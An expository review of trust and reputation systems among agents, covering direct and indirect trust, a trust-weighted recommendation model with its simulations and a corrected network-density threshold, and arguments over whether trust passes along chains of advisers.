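# Trust and reputation propagation among autonomous agents: how trust-weighted recommendations shape collective performance

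## Trust, reputation and recommendations: the basic terms

Agents, which may be people or computer programs, use trust and reputation systems to decide whom to rely on when they cannot check everything themselves. In the simplest versions, each agent keeps a score for every other agent it deals with, raising it after good experiences and lowering it after bad ones. Computer scientists have studied such systems since the 1990s, borrowing from economics, sociology and psychology. They study how a single agent should set its scores and what happens to a population when everyone chooses advisers this way.

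Suppose Ada buys supplies for a chain of bakeries and needs a new supplier of cake boxes, a trade Ada knows nothing about. The example works the same way whether Ada is a person or a purchasing program. Trying every firm would cost too much, so Ada asks for recommendations. Ben, who has given Ada good advice for years, recommends a firm called Northgate. Cleo, whose advice has been right slightly more than half the time, recommends Quayside. Dan recommends Millbrook. Ada has never dealt with Dan, but Ben has and thinks highly of Dan's judgement.

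Counting votes gets Ada nowhere, since each firm has one. All Ada can do is weigh the advisers.

### The trust network

In this setting, an agent is anything that can ask for advice, give it and act on it. A recommendation is a message in which one agent tells another how good some option is, and the recipient is free to ignore it. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes make a similar distinction in *Using Recommendations for Managing Trust in Distributed Systems*, where a printer can be the subject of a recommendation but only an agent can make or receive one.

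Direct trust, written T, is a number from 0 to 1 that one agent keeps for another it deals with, measuring how far it relies on the other's recommendations. A value of 1 means complete reliance, 0 means none, and 0.5 is neutral. Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer use this scale in *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network* and start every pair of neighbours at 0.5. Suppose Ada's direct trust is 0.8 in Ben and 0.6 in Cleo, and Ben's direct trust in Dan is 0.9. Centred trust, x = 2T − 1, moves the neutral point to zero, which simplifies some formulas. Ada's centred trust is 0.6 in Ben, 0.2 in Cleo, and 0 in a neutral newcomer.

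A trust network shows each agent as a point, with an arrow from the agent who trusts to the one trusted and the trust value written on the arrow. In mathematical terms, it is a directed graph with weighted links. "Directed" means that the arrows run one way, so Ada's trust of 0.8 in Ben does not indicate how much Ben trusts Ada. Ada's network has arrows from Ada to Ben, from Ada to Cleo and from Ben to Dan, but none from Ada to Dan.

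Missing arrows are normal. Epinions, a consumer-review site, let its members list the reviewers they trusted. The site had more than 700,000 users, but Victor, De Cock and Cornelis report in *Trust and Recommendations* an estimate that the average member had listed about 1.7 people. Almost every member was therefore at least as far from almost every other member as Dan is from Ada.

### What the number means

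A trust value of 0.8 can be a probability, meaning that Ada thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben's next tip will be good. It can also be a degree of trust, as when people say they trust somebody "quite a lot", and then only the order of the numbers carries much meaning. Victor and colleagues classify the models in the literature by this distinction, and both kinds are common.

Neither reading settles what Ada should do. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, separates reliability trust, an estimate of how likely somebody is to come through, from decision trust, the willingness to depend on them in a given situation. His example is an old, frayed rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, with the same opinion of the rope, because the alternative is worse. T is an estimate of reliability,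 so a value of 0.6 might be plenty for a trial order of fifty boxes but far too low for a year's supply.

The economist Oliver Williamson took this point much further in 1993 and argued that models of economic exchange should drop the word "trust". In his view, reliability, utility and risk are enough to describe such exchanges, and trust belongs to love and friendship, where people do not keep track of what they gain and lose. Jøsang replies that theories of risk take the probabilities as given, whereas trust systems exist to collect evidence about strangers, pass it on and combine it. The reply seems right, but it concedes that T is an estimate of reliability, and the interesting part is where that estimate comes from.

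A single number also loses information. Ada might hold 0.5 for a complete stranger and 0.5 for an adviser with ten good tips and ten bad ones, though she has evidence only about the adviser. Victor and colleagues show the same loss in systems that record trust and distrust separately and then subtract distrust from trust. An agent with trust 0.2 and distrust 0 gets the same score, 0.2, as an agent with trust 0.6 and distrust 0.4. Many models still use one number per link because it keeps the mathematics manageable.

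### Trust in work and trust in advice

Trust is always for a particular purpose, which Jøsang calls its scope. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car, but it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with either her child or her car. So every arrow Ada uses has to be about the same purpose, in this case buying packaging.

Even within one scope, being good at something is different from being good at judging who else is good at it. Jøsang calls trust in somebody's own performance functional trust, and trust in somebody as a judge of others referral trust. When Alice asks Bob for a mechanic and he recommends Eric, she relies on Bob's judgment of mechanics and on Eric's skill with engines. In a longer chain of recommendations, the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust.

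In Ada's case, Dan knows the box suppliers and Ben vouches for Dan. This reveals a weakness in the numbers above, because Ben earned his 0.8 by giving Ada good tips about suppliers, and someone can be excellent at buying boxes but hopeless at judging other buyers. Strictly, Ada should keep two scores for Ben, one for his knowledge of suppliers and one for his judgment of other buyers. Jøsang notes that practical systems often keep only one, because the data needed to separate the two may not exist.

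Indirect trust is trust that an agent works out from a chain of direct trust. Ada trusts Ben at 0.8 and Ben trusts Dan at 0.9, so Ada can combine the two values to estimate how much to trust Dan. Whether she should then give Dan more weight than Cleo, whose trust value is 0.6, depends on the rule for combining 0.8 and 0.9.

Reputation is something else again: one score for an agent, shared by everyone. A trade association might publish a rating of 0.9 for Cleo, and Ada, after some poor tips, might still hold 0.6. There is nothing contradictory in this. People say that they trust somebody because of a good reputation, and they also say that they trust somebody in spite of a bad one, and Jøsang uses the pair of remarks to show that private experience can overrule the public score. (The vocabulary was not always so tidy. In Abdul-Rahman and Hailes a "reputation" is an entry in one agent's private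 records, which is closer to what most later authors call trust.)

### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Suppose Ada cares most about how the boxes look on the counter. Ben likes plain brown card, Cleo likes gold lettering, and neither is mistaken. This is a matter of taste, a choice whose best answer differs between agents. If Ada cares most about whether the boxes keep out grease, the choice is a matter of fact, because the right answer is the same for every baker.

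This difference affects what Ada can learn from a disagreement. An adviser who keeps recommending boxes whose looks Ada dislikes may simply have other preferences and be a good adviser for somebody else. Ada should look for advisers who like the same things. An adviser who keeps getting grease wrong is careless, dishonest or perhaps just badly informed, and is a poor adviser for everyone. A low T can therefore reflect a difference of taste in one setting and unreliability in the other, although the arithmetic may be identical.

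A different kind of software was developed for each case. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many "customers like you also bought" lists, is designed for differing tastes. It groups users who have rated things alike and passes recommendations around within the group. Reputation systems are built on the assumption that everybody should judge a given service in roughly the same way. In Jøsang's example of a file-sharing network, users disagree about films and music but all agree that a file with a virus is bad.

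Problems arise when ratings of one sort go into a system built for the other. Suppose half of all bakers love Northgate's plain boxes, the other half hate them, and every order arrives on time. A reputation system averages the ratings and gives Northgate a middling score, which matches nobody's experience and looks like the record of a firm that fails every second customer. Jøsang suggests filtering reputation scores so that each user sees only ratings from people with similar tastes. That could help with ratings of the boxes' looks, but it would discard good evidence about grease, and most real purchases involve both kinds of judgment.

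### Where the idea came from

Attempts to give programs a working notion of trust go back to Marsh's (1994) doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*. Marsh wanted artificial agents to be able to decide when to cooperate with others they could not fully predict. He put trust on a scale from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excluded +1 because, in his view, trust involves assessing the other party, and an agent with total trust has stopped doing so.

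Marsh's thesis distinguishes among an agent's general disposition to trust, its trust in a particular agent, and its trust in that agent for a particular task. Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane. An agent cooperates when its trust for the task exceeds a threshold. The threshold can change with the situation, so the formalism already covers cases similar to the frayed rope example.

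Marsh mostly studied how one agent judges another. In the late 1990s, Abdul-Rahman and Hailes examined what third parties can add. They argued that computer security was addressing the wrong question, since a digital signature can help show where a program came from but not whether the programmer was any good. They proposed a protocol in which agents ask each other for recommendations. For example, Alice wants to know about Eric, a mechanic, and asks Bob. Bob cannot say, so he forwards the question to Cathy, who knows Eric's work and rates it 3 on a scale from −1 to 4. Bob passes the rating back to Alice, along with the names of those who handled it. Each agent keeps its own records and draws its own conclusions, with no central record of who trusts whom.

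In a later model by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes (2000), agents decide whose opinions to trust more and gradually adjust how they interpret another agent's subjective recommendations. For instance, an agent could learn that a certain friend calls everything "good".

In the 2000s, researchers and websites applied these ideas to large numbers of users. People on file-sharing networks were downloading from strangers, so researchers designed EigenTrust to compute a score for each participant from everyone's record of good and bad exchanges. Epinions let its members build a "web of trust" of reviewers and, later, a list of reviewers to block. FilmTrust, a film-rating site with a social network, asked its users to rate their acquaintances' taste in films from 1 to 10. These early applications involved both taste and fact, since Epinions and FilmTrust dealt largely in opinions, while a corrupted download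 was bad for everybody.

### Why the question is back

The agents in most of this early work were people using websites, or fairly simple programs in simulations. Developers have since built agents on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These agents can plan a task, use software tools and exchange messages with other agents, and they now literally face Ada's problem.

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) sets up a small version of it. Six agents receive the same question and one passage of text each. Two passages contain evidence for the answer and four are distractions, but the agents don't know which are which. Each agent first answers alone. In each of the next three rounds, a small learning program chooses a peer for each agent to consult, and the agent reads that peer's previous answer and revises its own. The program uses a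 separate record for every ordered pair of agents, so agent 1's record of agent 4 is separate from agent 4's record of agent 1. These records effectively form a trust network. After each revision, an evaluator compares the new answer with the correct one and updates the record, which can carry over to later questions. Ada has no correct answers to check against and learns only how the chosen boxes turn out.

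*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes markets in which agents can hire one another for specialised jobs, buy data or computing power from one another, and hold funds on somebody's behalf. Much of the technology for these markets is recent. The payment protocol x402, launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for online services as it uses them. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain from August 2025, sets up public registers of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. ERC-8183, another proposed Ethereum standard, from February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator decides whether to release it to the provider or refund it.

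In the model that Gatta and colleagues build for such markets, an agent's reputation depends on how good its ratings are and how long its record is. Agents with better and longer records get more business. But an agent's owner can often easily replace a damaged identity with a new one, which would be harder for a bakery supplier with a factory and a street address.

Ada's choice raises three questions. One is how trust passes from one agent to another. Ada has no record of Dan and has to base her opinion of him on Ben's, so she needs a rule for how much to reduce trust at each step and for what to do when two friends disagree about the same stranger.

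Trust also changes with experience. Suppose Ada follows Cleo's advice and the boxes arrive soaked. Ada's trust in Cleo, currently 0.6, should fall, but it is not obvious how far, or how many good tips should restore it. A rule that cuts trust sharply after a failure protects Ada from bad advisers, but it may also lead Ada to ignore a good adviser who was unlucky once.

The last is the effect on the group, since Ben, Cleo and Dan also have purchases to make and ask others for recommendations. The usual measure is collective performance, the average over all agents of the value each gets from the option it chose. A natural comparison is a group whose members ignore trust and pick at random among the recommendations they receive. A habit that serves Ada well could still leave the group worse off, for example if everybody relied on the same few advisers and nobody tried a new supplier.

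## How private trust scores can improve everyone's choices: the basic model

When an agent asks for advice on buying something, such as an oven or a delivery van, the advice it gets is affected by trust scores that other agents keep for private use. Walter and colleagues modelled a whole population that shops this way to find out whether these scores improve the average purchase. In their simulations the scores usually help a great deal, even though no agent is trying to help the others.

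*Impact of Trust on the Performance of a Recommendation System* (Battiston, Walter and Schweitzer, 2006) uses the example of a newcomer to Switzerland who wants to buy Swiss wine and asks some friends, who ask their own friends. The newcomer gets three recommendations for brand a, two for brand b, and one for brand c, which comes from a friend of a friend who knows wine well. The newcomer goes with the majority, dislikes the wine, and next time pays less attention to the people who suggested it. Most people adjust their trust in a similar way without thinking about it, but nobody can do so across thousands of kinds of product. The 2006 model and its 2008 successor turn this habit into a procedure that software could follow.

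### Profiles, categories and experts

The 2008 model has N agents and a set of options sorted into categories. In the running example, the options are books, sorted into categories such as Swiss folklore or medieval archery. Each agent has a profile that assigns +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) to every option, with likes and dislikes balanced on average. In the simplest case, each category holds two options and the population has two profiles, so half the agents like what the other half dislike. With four options per category, two of them liked, six profiles are possible.

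Agents don't know their own profiles in advance and find out whether they like something by using it. The exception is one category in which each agent knows its own ratings from the start. Walter and colleagues call the agent an expert in that category, but because the model is about matters of taste, this expertise is knowledge of the agent's own preferences. An expert on archery books knows which archery books it likes, and an agent with the opposite profile would do well to avoid all of those books.

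Each agent has one-way links to some of the others, its neighbours, and keeps a direct trust value for each neighbour. The links are random, so an agent's neighbours are no more likely than other agents to share its tastes. The links stay fixed during a run, and all agents answer honestly.

### How a query travels

At each time step, every agent picks a random category outside its own expertise and asks its neighbours for something good in it. A neighbour that knows an option it likes sends back the name; otherwise it passes the question on to its own neighbours. Agents report only options they like, so they never warn each other about bad ones.

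The answer returns along the path the question took, and each agent on the way multiplies the answer's trust value by its own trust in the neighbour who passed it on. If Ada asks Ben and Ben has to ask Dan, Dan's answer reaches Ada with a trust value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Ada doesn't need an opinion of Dan and, in the 2006 version, doesn't learn who Dan is. After the purchase, she raises her trust in Ben if she likes what she bought and lowers it if she doesn't.

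Private scores can help other people. Ben gives low scores to advisers whose tastes differ from his, purely to protect his own purchases. Those scores also reduce the weight of the advisers' tips when they reach Ada through him. If Ada and Ben like the same things, his scores filter advice for her. Over time, Ada's single score for Ben comes to reflect all the advice that reaches her through him, including advice from people she will never meet.

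An agent that can answer a query doesn't pass it on. Ben would recommend his own supplier, Northgate, so Ada wouldn't hear through him about Dan's choice of Millbrook. Jamali (2010), in *A Distributed Method for Trust-Aware Recommendation in Social Networks*, similarly criticizes searches that work outwards from the asker and stop after collecting a set number of ratings, because they can miss somebody far away at the end of an almost fully trusted path.

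Queries could circulate through the network forever, so Walter and colleagues try two stopping rules. In an incomplete search, agents ignore any query they have already seen, and each recommendation comes back along a single path. *Enhancing Social Interaction* (Schweitzer, 2008), a talk about the model, describes this as processing one random path. In a complete search, agents still forward each query only once, but an agent with an answer can give it every time the query arrives. The asker then receives the same recommendation along all the available paths, each with its own trust value, but the search takes much more computation.

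### Choosing among the answers

Ada now has a list of recommendations, each with a trust value T. She could always take the most trusted one, but then she would learn nothing about the other advisers. In the model she draws one at random, with the odds tilted towards trust. A recommendation with trust T gets the weight

(T / (1 − T))^(β/2)

and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponent contains the choice sensitivity, β. At β = 0 every weight is 1 and Ada picks blindly. As β rises, she concentrates on the advisers she trusts most.

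Suppose three recommendations arrive with trust values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At β = 1, each weight is the square root of T / (1 − T), so the weights are 3, 1 and 1/3. Dividing each by their sum, 4.33, gives probabilities of about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08.

| Trust in the recommendation | Weight at β = 1 | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 4 | Probability under the 2006 rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
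| 0.9 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.988 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.21 |

The last column shows why the rule changed between the two papers. Battiston and colleagues used the weight exp(βT) for an option that the recommender likes. This gives even a recommender with zero trust a weight of 1, so agents would keep following recommenders they did not trust. Under the 2008 formula, the weight falls to zero as trust falls to zero, and grows without limit as trust approaches 1.

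If the same recommendation arrives along several paths, each arrival counts as a separate entry in the draw. A low-trust path therefore does little harm when a high-trust path to the same adviser exists. This matters a lot for the choice between the two kinds of search.

### Measuring the group

In this model, collective performance, written Φ, is the average rating that agents give their latest choices. It is 1 if everybody likes their choice, −1 if everybody dislikes it, and 0 if likes and dislikes cancel out. The 2008 version uses only ratings from the current time step, whereas the 2006 paper averaged over all of an agent's purchases so far, so early mistakes stayed in the score.

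A simple example shows how trust affects Φ. Suppose the population has two opposite profiles of equal size, and each agent hears one tip from a like-minded adviser, whom it trusts at T, and one from an adviser of the opposite profile, whom it trusts at 1 − T. At β = 1, the agent chooses the good tip, which comes from the like-minded adviser, with probability T. The average rating is then T − (1 − T) = 2T − 1, which is the centred trust x. So Φ is 0 at the start, when all trust is 0.5, and reaches 0.8 once agents trust like-minded advisers at 0.9. A higher β can raise Φ without any change in trust. With T at 0.7, Φ is 0.4 at β = 1 and about 0.93 at β = 4.

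Walter and colleagues also derive a general formula for Φ by assuming that trust has already settled. In the two-profile case, this means agents have a trust of 1 in others of the same profile and 0 in the rest. The formula then predicts a Φ of about 1 for any β above zero. This is correct but follows almost directly from the assumption, since agents who trust only their own profile have only good recommendations to choose from. They needed simulations for the harder question of whether trust settles this way at all when agents learn only from their own purchases and get much of their advice from strangers.

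### What the simulations found

The simulated populations had 100 agents and between 10 and 50 categories, with at least two options in each, and every agent was an expert in one category. The network was a random directed graph, meaning that a chosen number of one-way links were placed at random between agents. The density of a network is the share of possible links that exist, out of 9,900 in this case. Walter and colleagues varied the density from 0 to 0.20, where each agent has about 20 neighbours, and averaged their results over 100 runs.

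Without anyone coordinating them, agents developed trust close to 1 in neighbours with the same profile and close to 0 in neighbours with the opposite profile. Chains of high trust formed between like-minded agents several steps apart. Over 500 time steps, Φ climbed to a stable level that could come close to the maximum of 1.

In a variant, the agents went through a learning phase before measurement began, trying out their direct neighbours' advice in the neighbours' own fields. Φ was then at its best from the first step. Ordinary runs eventually reached the same level, which suggests that agents can perform well without special preparation. It is less clear whether the learning phase was worthwhile, because Φ does not count any bad purchases the agents made during it.

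In a very sparse network, agents get useful recommendations for only a fraction of their queries, and Φ is low. As the number of links grows, Φ rises along an S-shaped curve and then levels off, presumably because agents can already reach the advisers they need. Walter and colleagues expect the rise to be steeper in larger populations.

Experts become scarce as the number of categories grows. With 100 agents, two equally common profiles and 10 categories, each category has ten experts, five of whom share the asker's tastes. With 50 categories, each has only two experts, one of each profile, so every agent depends on finding one particular individual for each kind of purchase. Even in this extreme case, Φ reached its maximum under complete search, given enough links, but it was much lower under incomplete search.

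An incomplete search can lead an agent to follow the wrong expert, as this example with made-up numbers shows. Ada wants an archery book. The only two experts are Eva, who shares Ada's tastes, and Gus, who has the opposite ones. Ada has two neighbours: Ben, who is like-minded, and Fay, who isn't. Suppose trust between like-minded agents has reached 0.95 and trust between opposites has dropped to 0.05. In an incomplete search, the path each answer takes is a matter of luck. If Eva's answer comes through Fay, it arrives with trust 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If Gus's answer comes through Ben, it arrives with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Both values are tiny, but the choice rule compares them with each other, so at β = 1 Ada follows Gus about 82% of the time.

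A complete search also delivers Eva's answer through Ben, with trust 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and Gus's answer through Fay, with trust 0.0475. Ada now follows Eva about 87% of the time, although nobody's trust has changed, because the list now includes the good path to Eva. When a category has five like-minded experts, Ada can still choose well if the search reaches a few of them only through bad paths, which is why incomplete search does so much better with 10 categories than with 50.

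As written, the procedure also lets agents answer queries from experience, once they have bought something they like in a category. Over 500 steps an agent shops in each of 50 categories about ten times, so nearly every agent would soon know something about nearly every category, and knowledge would no longer be scarce. The results for scarce knowledge make more sense if only the original experts answer.

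### A weak opponent

Walter and colleagues compare these results with a baseline in which agents pick a recommendation at random. They call this baseline frequency-based because agents are more likely to pick an option that more advisers recommend.

With two equal and opposite profiles, the baseline scores 0 on average. Half of the recommendations come from like-minded agents and lead to a rating of +1, and the other half come from opposites and lead to −1. An agent that asked nobody and took a random option off the shelf would also average 0, because every profile likes half of what is on offer. So in this setting the baseline is worth no more than having no advisers at all. (It does better when one profile is more common than the other, since a random tip then suits most of the people who receive it.)

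Any rule that treats all advisers alike fails here, however it counts votes. Even if agents always took the most popular recommendation, as the wine buyer did, they would still average 0, because neither camp outnumbers the other except by chance. The trust-based agents' lead over the baseline therefore shows that they learn whose advice suits them, and that what they learn is still useful after being passed along chains. But that lead doesn't show that a trust network compares well with the other ways people actually get recommendations.

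The obvious alternative to trust scores is collaborative filtering, which compares users' past ratings directly. Schweitzer discusses it in the 2008 talk as an existing approach. It would work very well in the two-profile world, because two agents who have rated the same book know at once whether they agree about everything or about nothing, while a trust score needs many purchases to show this. Schweitzer objects that collaborative filtering works badly for new users and gets no feedback on whether its recommendations succeed. The first objection is a little unfair, since a new agent in the trust model starts with 0.5 for everybody and knows just as little. A better defence of trust scores is that collaborative filtering needs access to everyone's ratings, whereas trust-based agents share only a recommendation and a number.

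In *Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks*, Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009) tested a different trust measure against collaborative filtering, using data from an internet community. They had tested the 2008 model only against the baseline.

### How many links the network needs

Agents need enough links to reach like-minded experts through other like-minded agents, because a path that runs through agents of the opposite profile carries almost no trust. According to Walter and colleagues, the total number of links must exceed (N − 1)/(2n²), where N is the number of agents and n is a profile's share of them. For 100 agents and two equal profiles, that means more than 198 links, or about two per agent.

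The argument builds on a standard result about random networks. A network with few links consists of small fragments, but once there are enough links, one connected part suddenly takes in a substantial share of the agents. *The shortest path to complex networks* puts this point at an average of one connection per agent, which means about N/2 links, since each link connects two agents. Because links are placed at random, both ends of a link belong to a given profile with probability n², so a fraction of about n² of all links lies inside that profile's group. Walter and colleagues require the number of links inside the group to exceed (N − 1)/2, which gives their formula.

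The formula is wrong, by this reference's own calculation. The requirement of (N − 1)/2 links is right for a group of N agents, but the group in question has only nN members, so it needs only about nN/2 internal links. The total number of links then has to exceed about N/(2n), which is 100 in the example instead of 198. The published threshold is too high by a factor of 1/n, which is 2 for a profile held by half the population and 10 for one held by a tenth of it.

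A second slip has the opposite effect. Links in the 2008 model are one-way, and a query can only follow them forwards, so the network needs more links for agents to reach one another in both directions. Coulson (2021), in *The strong component structure of the barely subcritical directed configuration model*, reviews results showing that if each possible one-way link exists with probability c/N, a large group of mutually reachable agents appears only when c is above 1. That takes about N links, twice as many as in the two-way case, and the condition for a profile group becomes N/n.

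| Profile's share of 100 agents | Published threshold, (N − 1)/(2n²) | Two-way links, N/(2n) | One-way links, N/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 198 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 792 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 4,950 | 500 | 1,000 |

For two equal profiles, the errors almost cancel, so the published figure of 198 happens to be close to the correct 200. For smaller groups, the formula is far off. At a share of 0.1, it requires half of all possible links. These results are also for very large networks, so they are only a rough guide for a group of ten. The formula first appeared in the 2006 paper, which calculates density as if links were two-way. The 2008 paper switched to one-way links but kept the formula.

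Even above the correct threshold, two agents with the same profile may have no path between them, contrary to what Walter and colleagues write. A large connected group can form and still leave out many agents with that profile. With 198 links, an agent has on average about one like-minded neighbour, and by the usual probabilities more than a third of agents have none and so have no fully like-minded path to anybody. With 400 links, twice the one-way threshold, a path through like-minded agents exists for only about 64% of like-minded pairs.

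For nearly all pairs to have such a path, a group of M members needs roughly M × ln M one-way links among themselves. A group of 50 needs about 196 internal links, which corresponds to about 780 links in the whole network, a density of 0.08. For an agent that needs one particular expert in each of 50 categories, 780 is a much more relevant number than 200. With 10 categories, the agent needs to reach only one of five like-minded experts in each, so fewer links should be enough.

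None of this undermines the simulations, which don't use the formula. But it means a designer should not use the published threshold to decide how many contacts to give each agent, especially where some tastes are rare.

### What the average leaves out

Φ is an average, so it doesn't show how the benefits are distributed among agents. A Φ of 0.8 could mean that every agent likes nine purchases out of ten, or that 90 of 100 agents like everything they buy and the other 10 dislike everything. The second pattern is a realistic concern because agents with rare tastes have fewer like-minded advisers to find. Walter and colleagues notice a version of this in the baseline. As a minority shrinks, its members make worse choices, but they also have less effect on the average because there are fewer of them.

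An agent's results also depend on where the links happen to fall. When 200 one-way links are placed at random among 100 agents, about 13 agents have no outgoing links. Others may ask them for advice, but they have nobody to ask, so learning about trust can't help them.

Φ also leaves out the cost of asking. Battiston and colleagues state that each query has a cost, which they assume grows with the number of agents involved. In slides presented under the same title, *Impact of Trust on the Performance of a Recommendation System*, Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer (2006) define an agent's utility as a function of its preference and the cost. But the two papers measure performance only by how much agents like what they chose.

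That omission makes dense networks look better than they should. Each agent forwards a query at most once to each neighbour, so a single query can take up to one message per link, or 495 messages at a density of 0.05 and 1,980 at 0.20, not counting answers. Suppose each message reduced the payoff by 0.0005, on the scale where a liked purchase is worth 1. A query that used every link would reduce the payoff by about 0.25 in the sparser network and by 0.99 in the denser one, where it would wipe out nearly all the benefit of a perfect choice. Real queries would often stop earlier, since agents who can answer don't pass the question on. But queries would travel furthest when knowledge is scarce, which is also when agents most need the more message-heavy complete search.

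If the model included the burden of messaging, the flat part of the density curve would slope downwards. The best network would then have only slightly more links than it takes to reach the plateau. Beyond that, the extra messages from each new contact would outweigh the improvement in choices.

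## Should trust pass along a chain of agents?

When Ada weighs Dan's advice by multiplying her trust in Ben by Ben's trust in Dan, she assumes that trust can pass from one agent to the next. Walter and colleagues build their model on this assumption, though they acknowledge "fierce discussions" about it among researchers. There is good reason to reject it in network security, where it could mean accepting a cryptographic key only because someone vouched for it. Designers of recommendation systems usually accept it, but reduce trust somewhat as the chain gets longer.

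A relation is transitive if it carries over automatically. If Ada is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Dan, then Ada is taller than Dan, and nothing else about them matters. Trust clearly isn't like that. The claim worth defending is weaker and needs more premises:

1. Ada trusts Ben's referrals.
2. Ben trusts Dan.
3. Ben's grounds for trusting Dan are relevant to what Ada needs.
4. Ben reports his opinion honestly.
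5. So Ada has some reason to trust Dan.

The conclusion is only that Dan deserves some credit that a stranger wouldn't, and Ada may know other things that outweigh it. Even so, each premise can be false.

### Judging other advisers

Ada trusts Ben mostly because of his tips about suppliers, but the chain depends on his opinion of another adviser. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the step from trusting Ben's tips to trusting his opinion of advisers as an extra assumption. Suppose John trusts Mary to organize scientific meetings, and Mary trusts Peter to do the same. John might reasonably think that a good organizer can recognize another one, but there is no guarantee. In other cases the assumption is plainly false. A patient may trust a doctor's medical advice completely but not the doctor's choice of mechanic, because the patient knows that mechanics regularly swindle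 the doctor.

Falcone and Castelfranchi criticize Jøsang's formal work for considering only whether a recommender is sincere. A sincere recommender can still have no idea what makes a good mechanic.

Jøsang, building on earlier work with Pope, adds that whatever the first agent wants from the last must fall within the scope of every earlier link in the chain. If Alice trusts Bob to recommend car mechanics, she can also ask him who should change a wheel, because changing wheels is part of a mechanic's job. But if she trusts him only to recommend someone who can change a wheel, that trust doesn't extend to finding someone who can repair an engine.

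### What Ben's trust in Dan amounts to

Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that one agent trusts another when its estimate of the other exceeds some threshold, which is lower for a reckless agent than for a prudent one. If Ben's threshold is 0.55 and Ada's is 0.8, Ada can hear that Ben trusts Dan and still not know whether Dan meets hers. It helps if Ben gives a number, as agents do in the 2008 model, provided that he and Ada use the scale the same way.

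Ben's opinion of Dan also has to come from his own experience. If Ben trusts Dan because Cleo does, and Cleo trusts Dan because Ben does, neither of them has any evidence, and Ada could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Jøsang therefore requires agents to base referrals only on first-hand experience, or to remove the second-hand part before passing an opinion on.

### Reasons that apply only to Ben

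Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives an example in which everyone is honest and the chain still fails. Bob rightly trusts Carol, whose garage gives him excellent service, and he truthfully recommends it to Alice. But Carol treats Bob well because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal.

Falcone and Castelfranchi explain such cases by separating competence from willingness. A mechanic who is competent for Bob is likely to be competent for Alice, but willingness depends more on the relationship. Alice can expect the same effort if the mechanic works hard for money, but not if the mechanic is repaying Bob for an old favour. Trust can even make someone more reliable, as when a person tries harder because a particular friend depends on them. Bob may count on this effect, but Alice's reliance might not produce it.

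Their example of delegated work is probably closer to how software agents hire one another. John trusts Mary to organize a meeting, and Mary delegates the registration to Peter and the sponsorship to Alice. Even if John is right to expect a good meeting, he may have little reason to hire Peter directly, because Mary may have been making up for Peter's shortcomings.

In matters of taste, trust should rest on shared preferences. Ben may trust Dan because they both like plain brown card, but that gives Ada no reason to trust Dan if she wants gold lettering.

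### Trust without consent

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to any account in which one agent can add to another's trust assumptions without the other's consent or even knowledge. Christianson later called this promiscuous transitivity. If trust worked this way and Alice trusted Bob, Bob's decision to trust Rob would make Alice trust Rob too, even though she believes Rob is an attacker.

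Something like this can happen with certification authorities, the organizations that vouch for cryptographic keys on the internet. When they are arranged in a tree, a user's authority may not know the key the user wants, so it asks the authority above it, which asks another one below. Christianson points out that all the authorities then have to trust one another, and each user has to trust the entire tree.

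He suggests that people confuse trust with reliance, which does pass along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob to issue a safety certificate for her software, and Bob relies on Carol to run the tests, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. But she may not have to trust either of them if she can repeat the tests herself.

Christianson also attempts a proof of strict transitivity to see where it fails. Alice hears Carol say something. Bob trusts Carol, so he would believe it if he knew what she had said. Alice trusts Bob's competence and believes what he believes, so it seems she should believe Carol. Oddly, the proof does not require Bob to be honest with Alice. It fails because it assumes that Carol's words mean the same to Bob as they do to Alice.

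In his counterexample, adapted from the earlier paper, Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's key and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She can broadcast the key so that Bob still has it, or destroy it so that nobody else gets it. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this is a secret message meaning that Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice thinks the string is the key. Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, yet Alice believes something false. Bob hasn't betrayed her, since he never said anything to her.

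This example does not refute the weaker argument for Ada's chain, because that argument requires Ben to report to Ada. The complaint about consent still partly applies. Ben sends Ada a tip and a number, and if he starts trusting a new adviser, that adviser will influence Ada's purchases without her consent. Ada can still control her score for Ben and how much she stakes on a purchase. That seems good enough for a trial order of cake boxes, but accepting one false key could expose everything the key protects. This difference in stakes explains much of the disagreement between security researchers and designers of recommendation systems.

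### The product rule

Even if all four premises hold, they don't determine how far Ada should trust Dan. Jøsang and Marsh (2012) write in *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* that there is no real or physical basis for translating transitive trust directly into mathematics. Any formula therefore depends on further assumptions, and different assumptions give quite different numbers.

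The most common formula, which the 2008 model also uses, multiplies the trust values along the chain. This is correct if each value is the probability that a link holds, the links fail independently, and a single failure ruins the advice. Trust then shrinks as the chain gets longer, so if every link has a value of 0.9, trust is 0.73 after three links and 0.53 after six.

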